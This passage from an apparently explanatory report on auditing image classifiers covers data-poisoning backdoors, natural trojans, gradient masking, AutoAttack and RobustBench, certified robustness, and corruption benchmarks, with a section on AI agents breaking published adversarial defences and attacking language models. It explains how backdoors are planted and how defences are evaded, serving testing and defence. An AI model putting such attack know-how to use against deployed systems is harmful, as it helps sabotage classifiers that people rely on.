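ρ is the poisoned share of the training set, p is the density of ordinary images in that region, and q is the density of triggered ones. Suppose that ρ is 1%. If the two densities are equal, the probability is only 1%, because ordinary images outnumber triggered ones by 99 to 1. If q is 1,000 times p, the probability is 91%. DSA therefore looks for changes that move images into regions where ordinary images are rare.

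The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the training images poisoned. The last column gives the success rate after the developer has retrained the network on a clean image set 2% as large as the training set.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 91.3% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended pattern | 90.6% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
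| Earlier image-specific attack (SSBA) | 91.1% | 48.3% | 0.0% |
| DSA | 91.1% | 97.8% | 60.2% |

DSA's main advantage is that it still works after the network is retrained on clean images. Retraining can correct the network only where there are clean images, and DSA puts its triggered images elsewhere. With 5% of the data poisoned, its success rate after retraining was 87.8%. Across CIFAR-10 and two other collections of colour images, it beat the next-best attack by 30 to 74 percentage points after retraining.

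The result depends on the attacker having a good substitute classifier to design the triggers with. After another form of retraining, the attack's success rate was 12.9% when Wang and colleagues used a much smaller substitute, compared with 78.7% for the largest they tried. The defences tested predate DSA, so one designed against it might do better.

Some of DSA's changes to images might also work as adversarial perturbations, without any poisoning, because part of its design process pushes each image towards the target label on an unpoisoned classifier. A tester can measure how often this happens by running the same altered images through an unpoisoned network, as Gu and colleagues did with their stickers.

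### Triggers that nobody planted

Attackers can sometimes find a pattern that works like a trigger in a network nobody has tampered with. One example is a universal adversarial patch, a single patch optimised to change the label of almost any image. Tao and colleagues found one for a publicly available ImageNet network. It covered 0.9% of the picture and produced the chosen label on 93.8% of 50,000 test images. A planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

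They searched 56 normally trained models, some of which classified text, and found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model. They count a weakness as a backdoor if the model is accurate on ordinary images, the same change makes it give most images of the victim class the target label, and a person would still give the changed images their original label. They deliberately leave the weakness's origin out of this definition.

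Natural triggers often contain features of the target class. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network misclassified 78% of hummingbird photographs when the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, were placed in the corner. The network had reasonably learned to recognise juncos partly by their eyes and beaks, but it gave those features too much weight when a hummingbird filled the rest of the picture.

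TrojAI called these weaknesses "natural trojans", and they mattered to the programme because its detectors kept flagging clean models. In the first twelve rounds of testing, which covered text models as well as image models, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged 126 of 1,730 clean models. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a natural trojan, and Reese and colleagues treat these models only as candidates.

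Estimates also depend on how large a pattern counts as a trigger. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. When they had a scanner search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552. A network should change its answer if a patch is large enough to hide the original object.

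TrojAI's staff tested natural trojans more directly by optimising patches against traffic-sign classifiers. The patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the programme's planted triggers. Planted triggers nearly always worked. Apart from patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, no optimised patch succeeded more than 80% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack".

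That conclusion may not hold for ordinary models, because the programme had hardened its networks with adversarial training, partly to make planted triggers easier to distinguish from adversarial patches. Tao and colleagues got their 93.8% figure on an ordinary network that anyone could download.

The same experiment showed that patterns other than the original trigger can activate a planted backdoor. One optimised patch on a sign had the same effect as a planted colour filter. Blocking the known trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) addresses this problem of alternative triggers.

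Reese and colleagues also looked for natural trojans that come from shortcuts in the training data. Their example is a classifier that learns to associate football pitches with schools, which an army could exploit by building a pitch on its base. To test for such shortcuts, they trained a classifier on satellite images and compared its errors across times of day, seasons, regions and levels of cloud cover. Its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning.

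This is weak evidence of a usable trigger. The analysis assumes that time and region are independent, but satellites may photograph different regions at different hours, so the region could explain the result. A usable trigger must also reliably produce the label an attacker wants, and a higher error rate doesn't show that.

### Whether the cause matters to an auditor

Liu and colleagues argue that auditors should distinguish planted backdoors from natural ones. A false accusation harms an honest developer, and a buyer may be able to accept a natural weakness but should reject a sabotaged model. Tao and colleagues consider the two equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. Liu and colleagues also found planted backdoors easier to fix, but Tao and colleagues report that retraining can remove natural ones while reducing accuracy by less than 2%.

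An auditor deciding whether a system is safe to use should hold both to the same standard and report how often the pattern works, how large it has to be and what access an attacker would need to find it.

The access an attacker needs often depends on whether the trigger was planted or occurs naturally. Someone who planted a trigger already knows it, but a natural one has to be found, usually with the model's weights or a good substitute model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that work only for someone with a secret key, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness. A planted backdoor also gives the buyer reason to distrust the supplier's other models.

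It can be hard to tell a deliberately planted backdoor from one created by accident, for example through careless labelling. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that even the training data can't reveal which it is without assumptions about what normal data looks like. If every photograph of one class has the same watermark, a saboteur may have added it, or one photographer may have taken them all. Hundreds of training images with the same sticker and the same wrong label would be much stronger evidence of tampering. Without such evidence, an auditor who finds a pattern that causes misclassification 95% of the time has good reason to fail the model, but not to accuse its supplier of sabotage.

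## Testing a classifier against adversarial inputs

An accuracy test on unaltered images reveals nothing about adversarial perturbations, so a tester has to attack the classifier. The aim is to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may make the worst allowed change to each. An image x with the correct label y counts towards robust accuracy only if:

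f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An image is robust only if the classifier correctly labels every altered version within the attacker's budget, and there are too many versions to check. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings, which gives the attacker about 10^3,780 pictures to choose from. A strong attack tries a few thousand of them. A single wrong label proves that the image isn't robust, but if all the labels are right, the tester knows only that this search failed.

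Accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower the figure. In *RobustBench*, the guide to their public benchmark of defences, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test a hardened CIFAR-10 network on 50 pictures, of which it labels 46 correctly before any attack. Ordinary PGD leaves 29 correct, or 58%. Two stronger attacks on the same network leave 26, or 52%.

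The number of images adds a separate uncertainty. With only 50 images, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Those images happened to be harder than average, so the same network scores 59.5% on a larger test set, even under a stronger set of attacks. Testing more images would shrink the margin of error, but it wouldn't make a weak attack stronger.

A lower bound requires proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which somebody has proved that a correct label survives every allowed change, so:

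certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

One small network on the RobustBench leaderboard has both a lower and an upper bound on its robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, 32.24% of the test images are provably robust and 32.64% survive attack, so only about 40 of the 10,000 images remain undecided. This precision comes with low accuracy, since the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For the top-ranked network, 73.71% of images survive attack, but the leaderboard lists no certificate, so only the upper bound is known.

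### Gradient masking

The most common reason an attack fails on a vulnerable classifier is gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients without removing the vulnerability.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before passing the image to the network. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change like this has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. But if an attacker raises a value from 105 to 113, the rounded value jumps from 96 to 128, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 32. The classifier may be easier to fool than before, even though it would get a nearly perfect score on a standard PGD test.

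An attacker can get round a rounding step by applying it when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), gives a gradient that is slightly wrong but still useful. For defences that add randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, much as the designer of a physical patch averages over camera angles.

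Auditors can often detect masking because it breaks relationships that should hold between attacks. An attack that takes many small steps should lower accuracy at least as much as one that takes a single large step. An attacker with the gradient should do at least as well as one without it. A larger budget should never raise accuracy, and a budget of half the pixel range should reduce accuracy to chance, because it is enough to turn any picture grey.

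The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues showed no sign of gradient masking in two tests. A twenty-step attack reduced its accuracy more than a one-step attack did, and adversarial images transferred from a similar network reduced it less than a direct attack did. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had fooled the network on many images where PGD failed, gradient masking would have been the likely explanation.

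Passing these checks doesn't rule out gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of testing methods with an accompanying toolkit, describes how masking can appear even in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under certain choices of batch size and learning rate. The toolkit looks for masking by measuring whether an attack has reached a point where no further small step would raise the loss. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the toolkit flagged did mask gradients, but that figure doesn't measure how many cases of masking it missed.

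Purification defences have had a similar problem. They clean each picture before classifying it, using a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. Early tests approximated the gradient through this long random process and used too few random samples. According to Talluri, the apparent robustness collapsed when later researchers computed the gradient correctly and used enough samples, even when the system took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

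### Two rounds of broken defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven used steps such as rounding, some used randomness, and others passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training.

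Researchers who proposed defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, but these tests often missed weaknesses. Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and cut the accuracy of every one well below the published figure, although most had already undergone an adaptive evaluation. Many of the original evaluations had targeted the wrong part of the defence, or had used a complicated attack where a simpler one with a better-chosen loss would have worked.

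One of the 13 defences was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals survive, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. On RobustBench, a network with this defence kept 18.50% accuracy under the standard attacks, but only 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope from many nearby points instead of using the gradient at one, and reduced a different network with the same defence to 0.16% accuracy.

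*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. A vendor's own adaptive attack is better evidence than a standard attack, but its value depends on how hard the vendor tried to make it succeed. An auditor should ask who wrote the attack and whether that person had a reason to want it to fail.

### AutoAttack

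Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may get different results for the same defence. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack as a common minimum test, using a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The tester runs each attack on the images that the classifier still labelled correctly after the earlier ones, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail to make the classifier mislabel it.

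The first attack is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It catches classifiers that looked robust because testers ran PGD with steps that were too large or too small.

The second uses the same procedure with a different loss. Cross-entropy fails as a guide when a network's scores are very large. If the scores are 500, 300 and 100, softmax gives the leading class a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. The replacement, called the difference of logits ratio, is:

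−(score of correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For these scores, the loss is −(500 − 300) / (500 − 100) = −0.5. If the developer divides all the scores by 50, to get 10, 6 and 2, the loss is still −0.5. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change the labels or make the classifier more robust, and with this loss it no longer protects the classifier from the attack.

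The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, then checks whether that change fits the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between two classes as flat, estimates the boundary's position, and moves the image towards the nearest point on it. It can succeed on images where raising the loss leads the first two attacks in an unhelpful direction.

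The fourth is Square Attack, the score-based method described earlier. It is usually weaker than the others against a classifier that doesn't mask its gradients, but it can expose gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients.

Croce and Hein tested the AutoAttack set of attacks on more than 50 published models. Talluri reports that they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original figure in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The amount of computation varies with the classifier, because an image that the first attack succeeds on needs no further attacks. In tests by Scionis and colleagues with l-infinity budgets, AutoAttack needed about 190 computations per image for the weakest of 13 networks and almost 6,700 for one of the strongest.

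AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. Talluri cites a newer attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defences. Developers also know which four attacks it contains and can end up designing defences that resist little else.

### A public leaderboard

Croce and colleagues also run a leaderboard on which they test defences with AutoAttack. A fixed test can mislead when a defence masks gradients, so they accept only networks that have generally non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for those with a mathematical guarantee.

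The restrictions make it possible to compare many networks with little computation, but they exclude products that add random noise or clean their inputs. Auditors therefore can't rely on the leaderboard or an AutoAttack score to judge how robust such a product is. Croce and colleagues also accept results from outside researchers with better attacks, and rank each network by its lowest known accuracy under attack.

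In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker could still make it misclassify about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly. An ordinary network on the same list had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

Defences have improved, but slowly. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the leaderboard, close to the 45.8% they measured themselves. The current leader, from 2024, was trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real ones. Four other defences on the leaderboard have held up much worse, with robust accuracies below 1.4% despite clean accuracies between 89% and 94%.

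Some apparent gains have disappeared under closer examination, even near the top of the list. Three entries add a new component to a network that is also listed by itself, so readers can compare the two directly.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
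| MeanSparse, on an older network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, and AutoAttack's version of PGD, combined with BPDA, lowered its scores. Adversarial images made against the network without the neural ODE block also fooled the network with it. All three additions seemed to help by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack alone, but under the strongest known attacks, all three networks did worse than the ones they were built on. This removes the evidence that the additions help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because researchers have tried extra attacks on the modified networks and may not have tried as hard on the originals.

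The leaderboard's record for ImageNet, at the usual budget of 4/255, was about 59.6% in mid-2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a network, trained on images from across the web, that beat the previous record by 11.4 points, which would put it at about 71%. The leaderboard's top entry may not be the best network that exists, because a leaderboard covers only networks that have been submitted and tested.

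### One norm and one budget

The main leaderboard figures measure resistance to one size and one kind of change, and a buyer may need to know about others. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues measured the robustness of 30 hardened networks under the three norms described earlier and a fourth, l1, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An l1 budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker move 12 values across their full range, or all 3,072 values by about one level each.

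The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained against a particular kind of change. Each figure is the lowest that either AutoAttack or the researchers' own set of attacks produced.

| Kind of change used in training | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 66.5% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| l1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| l-infinity, l2 and l1 together | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
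| l0 (few pixels) | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The first network did very well on the usual test but lost nearly all its accuracy when the attacker concentrated the change on fewer pixels. The last network was the best of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at resisting changes to a small number of pixels, but among the worst under every other norm. Training against three norms together gave more even results, but did not make the network strong under every norm.

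Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 networks with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When each network faced the attack that hurt it most, its accuracy was worse than random guessing. Average accuracy across attacks was much higher, and in Talluri's own tests the average exceeded the worst case by 23.5 points. The worst case is the figure that matters for security because attackers can choose their method.

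Scionis and colleagues also tried to improve on AutoAttack. They used 17 networks to work out how to divide a fixed number of computations among seven minimum-distance attacks, giving more to whichever attack added most. They then tested the resulting sets of attacks on 13 other networks. Under the l2 norm, with 12,000 computations per image, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. For one ImageNet network, it fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under the l-infinity norm, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. The leaderboard's headline numbers, which use the l-infinity norm, are therefore probably closer to the truth than its l2 numbers, at least for networks without masked gradients.

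That condition matters because all seven attacks need gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a fair test of a defence that hides gradients. A tester would still need a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, and an adaptive attack if the results look suspicious.

Scionis and colleagues' method can save a tester money when comparing products. Running more attacks can only lower a measured curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose a tester has tested network A with 12,000 computations per image, and network B's curve is already below A's after 4,000. The remaining 8,000 can't bring B back above A, so they suggest rejecting B at that point. This is sensible but not conclusive, because both curves are upper bounds, and if A masks its gradients, its true curve could be lower than B's.

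### Small pictures and real attackers

A more basic objection is that these tests don't resemble the attacks a public body is likely to face. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and show things like frogs and ships, so a robust accuracy of 73.71% on them doesn't predict robust accuracy on passport photographs or baggage scans.

People who attack working systems have cropped or blurred their images or used printed patterns, and few of these changes would fit within a budget of 8/255. Resistance to small perturbations also does not reliably carry over to other kinds of damage. Croce and colleagues tested an ordinary network and three hardened ones on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, and the hardened ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case, though, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across many types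 of corruption.

Conversely, a classifier that fails under an l-infinity attack isn't necessarily easy to fool in the street, as the commercial cars that resisted most printed patterns suggest. The test is most relevant where an attacker can submit files directly, for example to an upload filter or an online identity check. For a roadside camera, a better threat model would be a patch of fixed area, simulated over many views. Testing with patches also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a patch that wasn't tried might still fool the camera.

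### Attacks by AI agents

The main obstacle to adaptive testing has been the expert time it requires. RobustBench gives this as a reason for relying on a fixed set of attacks, and adds that a test that differs for each defence is hard to standardise. If AI agents could write adaptive attacks, adaptive testing would need little expert time.

Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well agents can break defences. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with public code and found 211 suitable ones. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of those images. A defence counts as broken if accuracy falls to less than half its original level.

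The agent works in four steps. It first gets the defence running, so that it takes an image and outputs class probabilities. It then makes the whole computation differentiable, which often means working around a masked gradient. Next it runs FGSM to check that the gradient points in a useful direction, and finally it extends this to a multi-step attack.

The agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, got 31 of the 51 real defences running, made 22 differentiable, produced a working FGSM attack on 13 and broke 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before the defence's robustness mattered. No model tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. The later failures were more relevant to security. When a gradient existed but pointed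 in a useless direction, the agent never identified the right fix.

Scores rose quickly. In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these scores are best treated as a minimum for what an agent can do today. *Claudini* (2026) describes a more advanced result in a neighbouring field, where AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

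A perfect agent would not necessarily score 100%. The benchmark's rule counts the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues as broken only if an attack pushes its accuracy below 43.57%, half of its clean accuracy of 87.14%. The strongest published attack on the leaderboard lowers it only to 44.04%, so it would count as a failure. A score of 37% is therefore closer to the maximum possible score than it looks, although nobody knows what that maximum is.

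In 2025, one attempt by an agent to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At that price, a tester can reasonably run several agents against every system under audit, in addition to AutoAttack, and repeat the tests when better models appear. An attacker who obtains the classifier, or builds a good substitute, can do the same. A vendor's claim that breaking a defence would take a specialist several weeks may no longer be true.

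A tester can easily check an agent's success by running the altered images through the original classifier, not the agent's rewritten copy, and confirming that every change stays within the budget. Failures need more careful checking. If the log shows that the agent never got the software running, the attempt provides no evidence about the classifier's robustness. A vendor can prevent many of these wasted attempts by supplying code that runs on current software, including a version that gradients can pass through.

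### Proving that a label can't change

For a linear classifier, a tester can calculate the most damaging change instead of searching for it. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the most damaging change within a budget of 8/255 lowers the score by 0.96. If a picture of a cat starts with a score above 0.96, or a probability above about 72%, no attack within that budget can change its label.

One way to test a neural network is to pass ranges of values through it instead of single numbers. If each pixel can vary by up to 8 levels, the software calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take, then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the second layer, and so on to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no pixel changes within that limit can change the label.

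The ranges tend to widen at every layer, because the calculation allows for combinations of extreme values that no single image could produce. A proof can therefore fail for an image that is robust. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, as they did for the small network with 32.24% certified accuracy, but this is much harder for large and accurate networks.

### Randomized smoothing

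Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change for any perturbation with an l2 size below:

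R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. If σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a small move the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path, with the wrong label everywhere beyond it. If the leading label wins 90% of the votes, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the image. Moving the image towards it by an l2 distance of 0.16 cuts the leading label's share to 74%, and moving it by 0.32 cuts the share to 50%, which ends its lead. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other arrangement of boundaries, however irregular, can make the leading label lose votes faster. The proof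 therefore works for any network, including one too large to analyse in other ways.

The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the system estimates a lower limit from a sample. Suppose it classifies 100,000 noisy copies and all of them get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, p_A is then at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 when σ is 0.25. With 1,000 copies, again all given the same label, the radius is only 0.62. If the vote is too close, the system returns no label. Each certificate has a chance of being wrong, here at most one in a thousand, because the sample might be unrepresentative.

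An agency that buys a smoothed classifier should check how many noisy copies of each image it uses in daily operation. A vendor may certify the classifier with 100,000 copies per image and then run it with 100 to save time. The mathematical guarantee applies to the vote over all possible noise, and when that vote is close, a small sample can give a different result.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who published the formula in 2019, certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet test images at an l2 radius of 0.5. By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying each copy. Both figures are lower bounds, so a better attack can't reduce them, as it could a score under AutoAttack.

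But these radii are small. An l2 change of 0.5, spread evenly across a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by a third of one level. Covering the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 on such a photograph would take a certified l2 radius of about 6.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, and with σ at 0.25 even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies falls well short of that. Stronger noise extends the radius but also hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

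Visible attacks fall even further outside the certified radius. The patch in the earlier example, which covered 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture, has an l2 size of about 6.2, roughly 19 times the radius in the worked example. A slight shift or rotation of a photograph can also exceed the radius. Certificates of this type don't show whether someone has planted a backdoor in the network, and proofs about poisoned training data need different methods.

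A proof also depends on the software that produces it. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark that exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers. An auditor who receives a certified accuracy can check it with little work by attacking the certified images within the stated radius. If the method claims certainty, one successful attack would reveal an error in the proof or the program. With randomized smoothing, a handful of successful attacks among thousands of images could be due to chance, but a larger number would mean that something is wrong.

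## How adversarial robustness relates to ordinary accuracy

Corruption robustness is how accurate a classifier remains on images degraded by rain, a dirty lens or bad compression. Attack tests and certificates don't measure it, but reports often use "robust" to mean both this and adversarial robustness. A classifier can be strong on one and weak on the other, and its clean accuracy doesn't predict either one well.

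Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average performance over kinds of damage, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Suppose a tester damages one photograph in 100 ways and the classifier labels 95 of the results correctly. The photograph scores 0.95 on average but 0 in the worst case, because an attacker who could choose among the same 100 versions would pick one of the five that the classifier mislabels.

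### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption test, by using software to damage ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The test covers 15 kinds of damage in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each kind is applied at five strengths, making 75 damaged copies of the collection, or 3.75 million images. The test is meant for classifiers that weren't trained on these corruptions, because it measures how well they handle unfamiliar damage.

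Fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, so the scoring adjusts for difficulty by comparing each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error for fog = (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 kinds of corruption, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur.

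A classifier can improve its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on clean images. For example, if AlexNet's average error in fog is 80% and a newer network's is 56%, the newer network's corruption error is 56/80, or 70%. On clean images, their error rates are 43.5% and 24%. Fog therefore adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error and 32 to the newer network's, a ratio of 88%, so much of the newer network's apparent gain comes from its lower error on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated this second ratio and found almost no improvement between AlexNet and ResNet.

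File format affects robustness scores. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, are significantly harder to classify than images with the same corruptions applied in memory. An auditor comparing two vendors' scores should check that both used the same version.

### Strong on one property, weak on another

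Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured clean accuracy, corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in 326 ImageNet models. Their top-ranked model overall, EVA02-B/14, labels 88% of clean images correctly. It keeps 81% of that accuracy on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C, but only 21% under FGSM and PGD attacks. Across all the models, they found no significant correlation between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness.

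*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares networks of the same design with and without adversarial training. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. The figures are accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are 100% minus the mCE.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
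| Clean photographs | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| Corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | 55.4% | 40.7% |
| Unusual backgrounds and angles (ObjectNet) | 27.1% | 17.7% |
| Unaltered photographs chosen to be hard (ImageNet-A) | 41.3% | 14.1% |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Sketches | 40.1% | 45.1% |

Adversarial training made the network better at classifying drawings and worse at every kind of photograph. Liu and colleagues found that such networks rely more on shape and less on fine texture, which would help with sketches. The ImageNet-C score fell for all seven convolutional networks they trained with and without adversarial training, though it rose slightly for one transformer, a newer type. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues had found that adversarial training helps on average. Fog and low contrast seem to be the weak points, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against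 diverse image corruptions* (2020) also identifies them.

Larger models and models trained on more data tend to handle unplanned damage better. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on corruptions, changes of style and patterns laid over the picture, and measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had got right. This failure rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in model size. The larger models tended to have more training data, so the two effects partly overlap. Despite the paper's title, the researchers didn't optimise these changes against each model's gradient, so the results don't show that size protects against PGD.

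### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most effective known way to raise robust accuracy. It minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each training image:

choose weights θ that minimise the average of: max L(x + δ, y; θ) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each batch of images, the program first solves the inner problem by running PGD against the current network. It then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. This step changes the network, so the program has to compute new perturbations for the next batch.

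Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. Every PGD step adds another pair of passes, so training with ten steps takes about 11 times the computation. Liu and colleagues used only three steps on ImageNet, which takes about four times the computation, and they still left out some network designs because training them would have taken too much. Using fewer steps reduces the computation but produces weaker perturbations for the network to learn from.

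Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary network labelled 93.8% of clean test images correctly and none under a ten-step attack. After adversarial training, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. TRADES, a variant that penalises the network when its output changes under attack, reached 84.5% and 48.6%. Later methods have reduced the trade-off further, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls it hard to handle.

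### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that better training may never remove this loss of accuracy. They prove it for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each of which is very slightly correlated with the correct label but is mostly noise.

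Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone predicts the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average predicts the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move every value by 0.06 can shift that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which drops accuracy to 0.1%. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

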